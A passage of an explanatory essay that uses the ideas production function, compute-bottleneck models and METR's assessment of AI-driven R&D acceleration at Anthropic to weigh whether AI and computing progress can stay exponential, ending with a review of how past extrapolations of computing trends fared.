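For programming, A can stand for algorithmic efficiency, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ is 0.5. The exponent β measures how quickly each further 1% improvement gets harder as knowledge accumulates. If β is 0, a 1% improvement always takes the same effort. If β is 1, the effort doubles whenever A doubles, assuming λ is 1.

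The growth rate of A follows in three steps:

1. Dividing both sides by A gives its growth rate, g_A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ.
2. For this rate to stay constant, A^(−β) × E^λ must stay constant. If E grows at the rate g_E, that requires −βg_A + λg_E = 0.
3. Therefore g_A = (λ/β) × g_E.

So when β is above 0, knowledge can grow at a steady percentage rate only if research effort does too, and knowledge then grows λ/β times as fast as effort. This ratio, r, is the returns to research effort. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is 2 and effort grows 7% a year, efficiency grows 14% a year and doubles about every five years.

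The table covers a harder case, in which efficiency at first doubles every two years, as under Moore's law, and λ is 1. The second column shows what would keep efficiency doubling at that rate. The others show how long efficiency would take to reach various multiples of its starting level if the number of researchers stayed constant.

| β | Effort needed to keep the pace | Years to 2-fold | Years to 4-fold | Years to 8-fold | Years to 16-fold |
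|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Constant | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.5 | Doubles every 4 years | 2.4 | 5.8 | 10.6 | 17 |
| 1 | Doubles every 2 years | 2.9 | 8.7 | 20 | 43 |
| 2 | Doubles every year | 4.3 | 22 | 91 | 368 |

With a constant workforce, the first doubling takes 2 years if β is 0, 2.4 years if β is 0.5 and 2.9 years if β is 1. These times differ by less than a year, so we can't tell from a few years of fast progress whether growth will remain exponential. The differences become very large by the fourth doubling.

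Chollet's linear progress is a special case of the same equation. If K is knowledge as he measures it, and each step in K multiplies the difficulty of the next by a constant factor, then dK/dt = E × e^(−cK). When effort E grows exponentially, K grows linearly in the long run, as he says. But if we measure knowledge as A = e^(cK), each step in K multiplies A by the same factor. Then dA/dt = cE, which is the ideas production function with β and λ both equal to 1, and A grows exponentially when effort does. Chollet and the economists can therefore agree about the process even though he calls progress linear and they call it exponential. By either measure, progress slows if effort stops growing.

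### What steady progress has cost

Moore's law is the best-documented example of exponential progress that took ever more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Progress per researcher also fell sharply in the other industries, products and firms they examined.

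These figures give a rough value of r. An 18-fold increase in researchers is 4.2 doublings. Over the roughly 43 years to the mid-2010s, density would have doubled 21.5 times at a rate of once every two years, or about five times for each doubling of researchers. That is a very high return, and the workforce had to grow only about 7% a year to sustain that pace. But if the industry had kept its research workforce at its early-1970s level, the ideas production function implies that density would have doubled only about 10 times for λ = 1, or 13 times for λ = 0.5.

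Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* disputes that anything got "harder". It comments on an earlier version of the study, which gave a 25-fold increase in researchers. After 25 doublings since the early 1970s, chips were about 32 million times as dense. The next doubling would add as much density as all the previous ones combined, so the comment finds it unsurprising that it took 25 times as many people as the first. Measured by transistors added, each researcher had become enormously more productive. The comment is right that exponential growth is a strange thing to expect by default, but premise 2 assumes it. That premise depends on how much research effort each further percentage gain takes, and for chips this effort rose.

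Programming is a different field from chip research, and few people have measured how much effort progress in it takes. METR estimated this in July 2026 using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes over 82 records. Because the chips stayed the same, all of the gain came from better algorithms and code.

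METR interviewed two of the most active contributors about six of their records. Together, the six took about 140 hours and made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the related discussion, then raised those estimates by 58% because the model's estimates for the six known cases were too low. This gave about 16 hours for each further 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Early gains cost only around $200 for each 1%, because contributors were mostly importing techniques that other researchers had already developed.

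Halving the training time takes 69 successive cuts of 1%, so at METR's rate it would take about 1,100 hours of work, worth about $170,000. One person working full-time could do it in less than seven months. A 1% gain seemed to take about as much work when a run lasted three minutes as when it lasted one and a half. METR therefore estimates that β was close to 0 over this range, which would mean that a constant number of researchers could keep progress exponential. The contributors said this may be because their tools and intuition had improved, even though good ideas had become scarcer.

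This is the most direct evidence for premise 2, but it covers a single doubling on one small task, and METR doubts that β would stay near 0 over a wider range. The effort estimates are also rough. The AI model estimated about 7 hours for one record that took its contributor 40. The estimates leave out most of the time contributors spent thinking and talking about ideas, which one contributor put at 500 hours over a year. They also leave out the work of outside researchers whose papers inspired some of the records. If contributors came to rely more on outside research as the contest went on, the total effort behind each 1% was rising even though their own hours stayed the same.

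## Whether knowledge can keep growing if computing power does not

Researchers find better ways to train AI by running experiments, which require computing power. If computing power stopped growing, knowledge would therefore grow more slowly too. How much more slowly depends on whether research labour, human or AI, can replace the experiments that labs would lack the computing power to run. The main attempt to measure this produced two opposite results. AI has recently sped up research at Anthropic, but there is no evidence that it could have done so without more computing power.

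### Experiments as an input to knowledge

A researcher who thinks of a better way to train a model can seldom prove on paper that it will work. The usual test is to train one model with the change and one without it, then compare them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers and computing power each limit how useful the other is. Researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work, and the computing power is only useful for this if they have ideas worth testing.

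Experiments can use more computing power than the models they lead to. In one calculation for OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training compute is a tenth of the computation used for research and development. Some experiments also have to be large, because methods such as the transformer show most of their advantage only in large training runs.

A stall in hardware would do little to stop research on textbook algorithms, because a computer scientist can invent a faster sorting method, and prove that it is faster, with pencil and paper. But many textbook problems already have a method that matches a lower bound, which limits further speedups.

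### A model of a compute slowdown

The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues that a slowdown in computing power would delay AI rests on two equations. Y is the length of software task that an AI agent can complete, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and K is the computation spent on experiments:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × K^λ

The first equation makes task length depend only on effective compute. The second is the ideas production function, with experiments in place of researchers. If each growth rate g counts doublings per year, the result follows in four steps:

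1. Suppose that 1% more effective compute makes the tasks s% longer. Then g_Y = s × (g_C + g_A).
2. In the long run, g_A = (λ/β) × g_K, just as for researchers.
3. If a company always spends the same share of its computation on training and the same share on experiments, C and K both grow at the rate of the total, g.
4. Therefore g_Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × g.

Since s, λ and β are constants, halving g also halves g_Y. Whitfill and colleagues estimate s at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Each doubling of computing power would then produce 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) = 0.89 doublings in task length.

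The argument works only if s stays constant as models grow. A test of this compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the models in each family share nearly the same algorithms. A single value of s explained 91% of the variation in task length within the families, or 95% after an adjustment for models whose training text had not grown in proportion to their size. The largest models did slightly worse than predicted, and the test covered only two families. More importantly, it concerns only the first equation, so it provides no evidence that experiments alone limit the discovery of algorithms.

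The delays come from OpenAI's own spending projections. They are longer for harder tasks because less of the progress towards them happens before the slowdown.

| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| Week-long tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| Month-long tasks, 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| Month-long tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |
| Week-long tasks, 50% reliability, if s falls as models grow | 7 years |

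OpenAI's projections show growth in computing power slowing, not stopping, but the equations can describe either case. If K stays constant, algorithms keep improving, but no longer exponentially. Suppose that efficiency is growing 3.5-fold a year, the rate Whitfill and colleagues infer from task lengths, when computing power stops growing. With λ equal to 1 and λ/β equal to 0.95, efficiency would rise 2.2-fold in the first year and 12-fold in the first decade, compared with about 300,000-fold in a decade at the old rate.

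A slowdown is also the more likely case, since chips should keep getting cheaper after spending levels off. Suppose that the computing power available for AI research then grows 1.49-fold a year, the recent improvement in performance per dollar, instead of 2.5-fold, the recent growth in chip sales. It would double 44% as often. In this model, algorithmic progress would slow from 3.5-fold a year to 1.7-fold, and growth in effective compute from almost 9-fold a year to 2.6-fold. Growth would still be exponential, but algorithmic progress would not make up for the slower growth in hardware.

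Adding human researchers to the model changes the forecast only a little. In their appendix, Whitfill and colleagues give labour an exponent of 0.67 and experiments 0.33, and assume that OpenAI's staff keep growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of computing power then cuts the growth in task length by about 45% instead of 50%, mainly because training compute still affects task length directly. If computing power did not grow at all, then on the same figures efficiency would grow about 35% a year in the long run. Task length would double every five years, compared with every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Even that would require OpenAI's staff to keep growing at the same rate, which they could not do for long.

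Events since 2024 fit the model poorly. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an online post, task length has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. That is twice as many doublings a year, so under the model the growth rate of computing power should have doubled too. The growth rate of training compute for leading models changed much less. The post links the faster pace to reinforcement learning and predicts that it will end once that kind of training takes up a sizeable fraction of compute spending. Epoch AI also found acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models. A new kind of training can therefore break the link between computing power and progress for a few years, even if the link holds over longer periods.

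### If AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that labour is not a limit, and they acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself faster and faster on the same hardware. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that such a singularity is plausible once AI can do all the research. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would then find even better algorithms.

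The ideas production function gives the condition for this. In dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × E^λ, E is research effort.

1. If fixed hardware can run a number of AI researchers proportional to algorithmic efficiency, then E = cA, where c is a constant.
2. Substituting this gives dA/dt = θc^λ × A^(1−β+λ).
3. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, g_A = θc^λ × A^(λ−β).

As A rises, this growth rate rises if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β, so progress on fixed hardware accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate without any new chips or human researchers.

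The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| r | Time for the fifth doubling | Total time for a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 64 years | 98 years |
| 0.95 | 13.9 months | 5.4 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 7.6 months | 4 years |
| 3.6 | 1.6 months | 2.3 years |

Growth is similar at first whether r is 0.95 or 1.2. But if r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before, and the equation predicts infinite efficiency after 9.2 years. Efficiency can't be infinite, so some limit outside the equation would have to end the acceleration.

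Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI studied several kinds of software in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes their evidence as imperfect and mixed, with values above 1 possible. A later Epoch AI article by Ho and Whitfill gives the figure of 0.95 for OpenAI. Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, in their 2025 model of a software-only acceleration. METR's estimate from the NanoGPT speedrun, that β was close to 0, would imply a much higher r, but only over a single doubling on a small task. These estimates do not establish whether r is above or below 1 for leading AI models.

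The derivation also assumes that AI can do every part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* drops this assumption and separates two effects of better technology: the same chips do more research, and fewer tasks remain that only humans can do. In that model, research tasks complement each other, so a shortage of human labour for the remaining tasks can hold back the whole process. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments. The condition that r must exceed 1 also leaves them out, because it treats research as labour alone.

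### Can labour replace experiments?

Better researchers may need fewer experiments because they can choose more promising ideas, design more careful tests and learn more from small runs. But if some ideas can only be tested in large runs, extra researchers will eventually end up waiting for results.

Economists describe such trade-offs with the elasticity of substitution, σ. σ is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of computing power to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power. If σ is 0, the two inputs are useful only in a fixed ratio, like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels. The higher σ is, the more easily one input can replace the other.

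The next table shows how much research effort grows when labour increases but the computing power for experiments stays fixed. It uses the standard equation for a constant σ, with equal weights on both inputs. The last column applies Whitfill and Wu's conditions for progress to accelerate on fixed hardware.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour | Maximum effort | Condition for acceleration |
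|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | β below 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | β below 0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit | r above 2 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No limit | r above 1 |

When σ is below 1, even an unlimited number of AI researchers can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. Progress could then accelerate only if each improvement made the next one easier (β below 0). Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

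If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1 divided by labour's exponent. The exponent estimated for OpenAI is 0.67, which puts the threshold at 1.5, well above the estimated r of 0.95. Efficiency would still grow on fixed hardware, but each doubling would take about 30% longer than the last. If the first took a year, a 32-fold gain would take about nine years.

### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies can easily replace labour with computing power, they should have responded by using a lot more of it per employee.

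Whitfill and Wu's first specification gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58 between labour and computing power. At that value, the two would be good substitutes, and a shortage of experiments would not prevent an acceleration.

The second specification counts experiments instead of raw computing power, because an experiment at nearly the scale of the best models takes more computation as those models get larger. Whitfill and Wu divided each company's research compute by its training compute to get the number of large experiments it could run. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though computation got cheaper. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a σ of 0 would mean that labour can't replace large experiments at all.

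There are good arguments for both. The first uses somewhat better data, but adding training compute to the equation completely changed the estimate of σ, which should not have happened if the first were correct.

Both estimates rely on a very rough assumption about research compute. Whitfill and Wu had one reported ratio of research to training compute, from OpenAI in 2024, and assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This makes the number of large experiments constant in their data, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Whitfill's later paper with Snodin and Becker puts experiment compute at nine times training compute, 27 times the ratio assumed here. An error in the ratio could affect the estimates of σ only if the true ratio changed over the decade. The headcounts also include staff who do no research.

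In reply to the pessimistic result, Forethought argues that more efficient algorithms have in the past let the same hardware run more and more experiments and training runs. But Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms help training and research in equal proportion. Suppose a company has enough computing power to run ten experiments at the scale of its best model, and a discovery makes all training four times as efficient. The company can now run 40 experiments that match the old model's performance. But if it uses the discovery to train a better model with the same computation as before, it can still run only ten experiments at the new model's level.

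The answer therefore depends mainly on whether researchers can learn enough from experiments much smaller than the best model. If results from runs a thousandth of the size carry over reliably, a company can do a thousand times as many tests. A fixed advantage like this does not change Whitfill and Wu's conditions for an explosion, but if AI systems kept getting better at predicting large runs from small ones, each improvement would raise the ceiling on research effort. Nobody has measured whether this is happening.

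Besides experiments, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, training compute and the computing power needed to run AI researchers as possible shortages. If the amount of hardware is fixed, experiments, training and AI researchers compete for the same chips.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI can speed up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. They examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its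 models for the work.

METR measured Anthropic's progress on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
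| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The result also depends on which unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate without the newest ones was about 1.7. All these figures are for well-specified tasks, and it is unclear how well they apply to messier work.

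METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which one would need to separate the effects of labour from those of computing power. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

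Anthropic's figures agree with the overall result. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The company's private report gave a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of that report's indicators.

A small experiment independently supports the claim that newer models make researchers faster. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. But timing a program is a quick and cheap test, so the task is a poor guide to research that depends on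 large experiments.

### Why this does not test flat computing power

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but this does not show that progress would continue if compute stopped growing. Progress that accelerates while compute grows at a steady rate may still depend on that growth. Anthropic's spending shows that its computing power grew quickly throughout the period. The assessment also does not establish how much of the acceleration came from extra experiments.

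Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much labour the acceleration would have required if experiments had not sped up. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If training compute supplied between a third and a half of the earlier growth in capability and is still growing at the same pace, algorithms must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for capability to grow twice as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

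Cotra then assumes that labour and experiments each have an exponent of ½. To make algorithms improve two to three times as fast through labour alone, labour must grow by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's employees informally report a gain of about 12-fold from internal models, which is close to her figure, but developers have misjudged such gains badly before.

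The required gain in labour is much smaller if Anthropic also ran more experiments. If labour and computing power for experiments both grow by a factor of two to three, so does research effort. METR's public figures fit this explanation as well as they fit Cotra's, but the two have very different implications for what happens if computing power stops growing.

Tadepalli thinks much of the acceleration came from extra experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, each additional unit of computing power becomes more useful, so a company has a strong reason to expand its experiments in proportion. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the doublings in progress and experiments for 45%. This split attributes 44 percentage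 points of METR's 80% to AI labour and 36 to the additional experiments.

This is an argument about what Anthropic should have done, because the amount of computing power it spent on experiments is not public. It also assumes that the company could get more computing power at a constant price. If extra chips are scarce, or the company must take them from paying customers, it will expand its experiments less, and AI will deserve more of the credit. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written digest of the post, reports that by Tadepalli's figures AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional computing power rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. The digest also quotes an Anthropic researcher describing the staff as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". This is only one remark, but it is what one would expect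 if experiments become the limit once AI has made coding much easier.

METR found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months. Globaia notes that METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and may be missing some. Even if METR is right, its finding applies to a company that expects to keep buying chips. Researchers can avoid a computing bottleneck because they no longer need more computing power or because they keep getting more, and only the first would help if the supply stopped growing.

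By Cotra's arithmetic, Anthropic's algorithms alone now add about 1.5 to 1.7 times as much capability each year as algorithms and training compute together used to. If training runs stopped growing but everything else continued, progress would still be faster than before AI joined the research. This is an argument for premise 4, but if the supply of experiments also stopped growing, the outcome would depend on σ, which is still unknown.

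A direct test would have to hold the computing power for experiments constant while increasing research labour. A company could do this by giving some research teams a fixed amount of computing power and others a growing amount. Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that the debate needs experiments. Better records would help in the meantime. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate their computing power. Data from a few years of such reports could replace the constant ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to assume.

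## How well extrapolated trends have predicted computing

Much of the case for continued growth rests on trend extrapolation, which means extending a curve fitted to past data. This method has a mixed record in computing. Moore's first ten-year projection was too high by a factor of about two, and the chip industry's 2001 forecast of clock speeds for 2016 was too high by a factor of five to seven.

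### The argument from past successions

Kurzweil expects another technology to take over when transistors stop shrinking. By his account, the price-performance of computing rose through five technologies in the 20th century: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each followed an S-curve, growing almost exponentially at first and then levelling off. Whenever one approached its limit, engineers moved to the next, so the combined curve kept rising. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on the computing needs of genetics, also describes the long trends in computing as several S-curves laid over one another.

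Successive S-curves add up to an exponential only if each new technology arrives on time. Suppose each technology has a ceiling about 1,000 times as high as the last, or ten doublings. If a new one takes over every 20 years, performance doubles every two years on average. If the next one takes 40 years, or arrives on time with a ceiling only 32 times as high, the doubling time rises to four years. The shape of the earlier curves doesn't determine when the next technology will arrive or how high its ceiling will be.

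In 2017 two computer scientists published a fuller version of the argument, in which exponential growth needs to occur at three levels:

- **Chips.** A chip consists of a huge number of identical parts, and twice as many parts can do twice as many steps.
- **Whole systems.** The fastest supercomputers became about 10¹² times as fast between 1965 and 2015, doubling roughly every 1.3 years. Engineers achieved this by also improving memory, cooling and the connections between chips.
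- **Users.** If each user persuades others to adopt a technology at a constant rate a, the number of users grows as e^(at) until few non-users remain. Their purchases pay for the next generation.

Companies switch to a new technology when the old one gives diminishing returns. The two scientists concluded that exponential growth would probably continue for decades more.

This explains why companies look for a successor, but not why one should exist. The same article gives the example of a car that travels 1,600 miles on a gallon of petrol, which plenty of people would buy but no known technology can provide.

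### What Nordhaus's data show

Kurzweil's argument depends heavily on the choice of data. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* fits a curve to "actual calculating devices and computers" but gives no rule for choosing them. A chart that follows the leading technology of each era will always show a chain of successes, because it leaves out the technologies that failed to take over.

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) covers 253 devices, from calculation by hand in 1850 to the computers of 2006. Its unit of computing power is roughly that of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. The table shows how long the inflation-adjusted cost of computing power took to halve, based on Nordhaus's estimates of how fast it fell.

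| Period | Time for the cost to halve | Fall over ten years at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | More than 100 years | 1.1-fold |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years | 91-fold |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years | 70-fold |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years | 38-fold |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years | 9-fold |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years | 1,700-fold |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years | 440-fold |

The largest disagreement with Kurzweil concerns the early machines. His fitted curve implies that price-performance rose about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940. Nordhaus found that computing capability rose perhaps tenfold from a skilled clerk to the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s, with a sharp break around 1944. His data for that period are crude, and estimates for the same machine differ by up to a factor of three. He also counted operating costs, which may explain part of the gap. But only very large errors could turn a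 tenfold gain into a 6,000-fold one, so the exponential trend probably began with electronic computers, not with the calculators of 1900.

Growth after 1945 was fast but irregular. In 1985, a forecaster extending the previous decade's trend would have predicted a 9-fold fall in cost by 1995. The actual fall was nearly 200 times larger. Nordhaus could not explain the earlier slowdown.

The series also gives little support to the idea that new technologies sustained the growth. Nordhaus points out that the gains of the last three decades he studied came from improving one technology, the microprocessor, so the fastest decade in the table involved no change of technology. Without the slow period before 1945, the record contains only the moves from relays to vacuum tubes, from tubes to transistors, and from separate transistors to many on one chip. All three happened within about thirty years,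 and the last still used transistors, so they are a very small sample from which to predict a sixth technology.

The philosopher Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, objects that believers in endless exponential growth assume chips will have a successor, while the chip industry worries whether it will find one. He adds that they then apply Moore's law, already an extrapolation, to other fields. For example, a small chip can take many more measurements from a drop of blood than older methods, but doctors can't use the extra measurements without progress in biology.

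Nordmann's other main argument is weaker. He doubts that technology is accelerating, because his grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived to see electric light, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics, and he has seen less change in his own life. But he is comparing how much inventions changed people's lives, and computing power could grow exponentially without changing them as much. He accepts that Moore's law predicted the progress of chips very well, and attributes this partly to the industry adopting it as a plan and spending heavily to meet it. If so, the law's past accuracy depended on companies' willingness to pay, which could change as costs rise.

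### Three forecasts and their results

In 1965, Moore projected the growth of chip complexity from only five data points, covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* reports that complexity then doubled nine times in ten years, against the ten doublings he had projected. His projection was therefore too high by about a factor of two, after growth of roughly 500-fold. The exact error depends on what one counts, because the device Moore plotted for 1975 was a memory chip with 16,384 bits, and a bit can take more than one component.

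The industry's own experts did worse at predicting clock speed. The 2001 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, the chip makers' shared plan, forecast on-chip clocks of 11.5 gigahertz for 2010, 19.3 for 2013 and 28.8 for 2016 (reproduced in Kahng, 2002). Actual speeds have stayed at 4 to 6 gigahertz. Between 2001 and 2013, the roadmap's forecast for annual growth in clock speed fell from 41% to 4%.

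A comment in an online discussion, *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, traces the reasons that successive editions of the roadmap gave for slower growth. The 2001 edition listed three reasons why clock speed would stop doubling with each generation. The limit on power consumption appeared only in the 2007 edition, three years after Intel had cancelled two of its planned processors. The roadmap's experts foresaw a slowdown but underestimated power consumption, the most important constraint.

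In an appendix published in 2005, Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second around 2023. An Nvidia H100 cost about $30,000 that year and did at most 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, using 8-bit numbers and skipping zeros. That is 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for $1,000, or 1/75 of the forecast. Without skipping zeros, it is 1/150. Chips sold at a lower profit margin probably came closer, but counting the price of a complete computer would make the shortfall larger.

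| Forecast | Target year | Predicted | Actual | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore: components per chip | 1975 | 65,000 | About half as many | 2-fold |
| Industry roadmap: clock speed | 2010 | 11.5 GHz | 4 to 6 GHz | 2- to 3-fold |
| Industry roadmap: clock speed | 2016 | 28.8 GHz | 4 to 6 GHz | 5- to 7-fold |
| Kurzweil: calculations per second for $1,000 | 2023 | 10¹⁶ | About 10¹⁴ | 75-fold |

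The 75-fold shortfall is equal to 6.2 doublings. If price-performance kept growing at its recent rate of 49% a year, the forecast would come true about 11 years late. At the longer-run rate of 32%, it would be about 16 years late. Only part of the error came from Kurzweil's assumption that growth would accelerate. Even if his curve had kept its 2005 growth rate, its figure for 2023 would have been 22 times too high. He also predicted that one cent would buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second around 2037. Reaching that from the H100 would require price-performance to double about every seven months for 14 years.

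### Tests on many technologies

A few famous forecasts aren't enough to show how reliable a method is. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested forecasting rules on 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer. It used hindcasting, which means fitting a rule to the data available by some past date and checking its forecasts against what happened next.

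The most accurate rule was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, was nearly as accurate. The errors differed far more between technologies than between rules. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two rules usually erred in the same direction.

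Moore's law and Wright's law perform alike because production has usually grown exponentially too. If cost is proportional to e^(−at) and cumulative production to e^(gt), then cost is proportional to production^(−a/g), which is Wright's law. But their forecasts would differ greatly if production growth slowed. Suppose cumulative production doubles every year and cost halves every two years. If cumulative production then starts taking four years to double, Wright's law predicts that cost will take eight years to halve, while Moore's law still predicts two. Spending on AI chips cannot keep growing at its present pace for long, and the historical data contain few such slowdowns to test the rules against.

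### A ten-year forecast with an error band

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong a forecast from Moore's law is likely to be. They treated progress as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of cost, y, changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The drift, μ, is negative when cost falls. The shocks, n, have a standard deviation of K. To forecast τ years ahead, one estimates μ as the average of the last m yearly changes and adds τ times that average to today's y. The forecast goes wrong for two reasons:

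- Each future year brings a new shock with variance K². If the shocks are independent, they add up to K²τ.
- The estimate of μ is itself uncertain, with variance K²/m. Multiplying the estimate by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which gives K²τ²/m.

The variance of the error is therefore K²(τ + τ²/m). For short records, this is also multiplied by (m − 1)/(m − 3), because K has to be estimated as well.

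Farmer and Lafond's data on transistor prices cover 38 years, which gives 37 yearly changes. The estimated μ is −0.50 and K is 0.24. A ten-year forecast then takes four steps:

1. The logarithm of the price should fall by 10 × 0.50 = 5.0, which is a 148-fold fall in price (e⁵).
2. The variance factor is 10 + 100/37 = 12.7.
3. The standard deviation is 0.24 × √12.7 = 0.86.
4. Two standard deviations are 1.71, or a factor of 5.5 in either direction.

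The band meant to contain the result about 95% of the time runs from a 27-fold to an 820-fold fall. This is still too narrow, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Adjusting for this, using the value that best matched the errors in their tests, widens the band to 15-fold at the lower end and 1,500-fold at the upper end. These correspond to halving times of 2.6 years and just under one year, respectively.

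Farmer and Lafond tested the corrected method by making 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. The errors grew with time about as the model predicted, though at the longest horizons progress tended to be slower than forecast. They also excluded 13 technologies that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in the past, without the whole record, could not have known which ones to exclude.

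Moore's five data points would have given a much wider error band. They contain only four yearly changes, which raises the variance factor for a ten-year forecast from 12.7 to 35. If the yearly shocks were as large as those in transistor prices, one standard deviation would be a factor of four. Moore came within a factor of two, so he was probably somewhat lucky.

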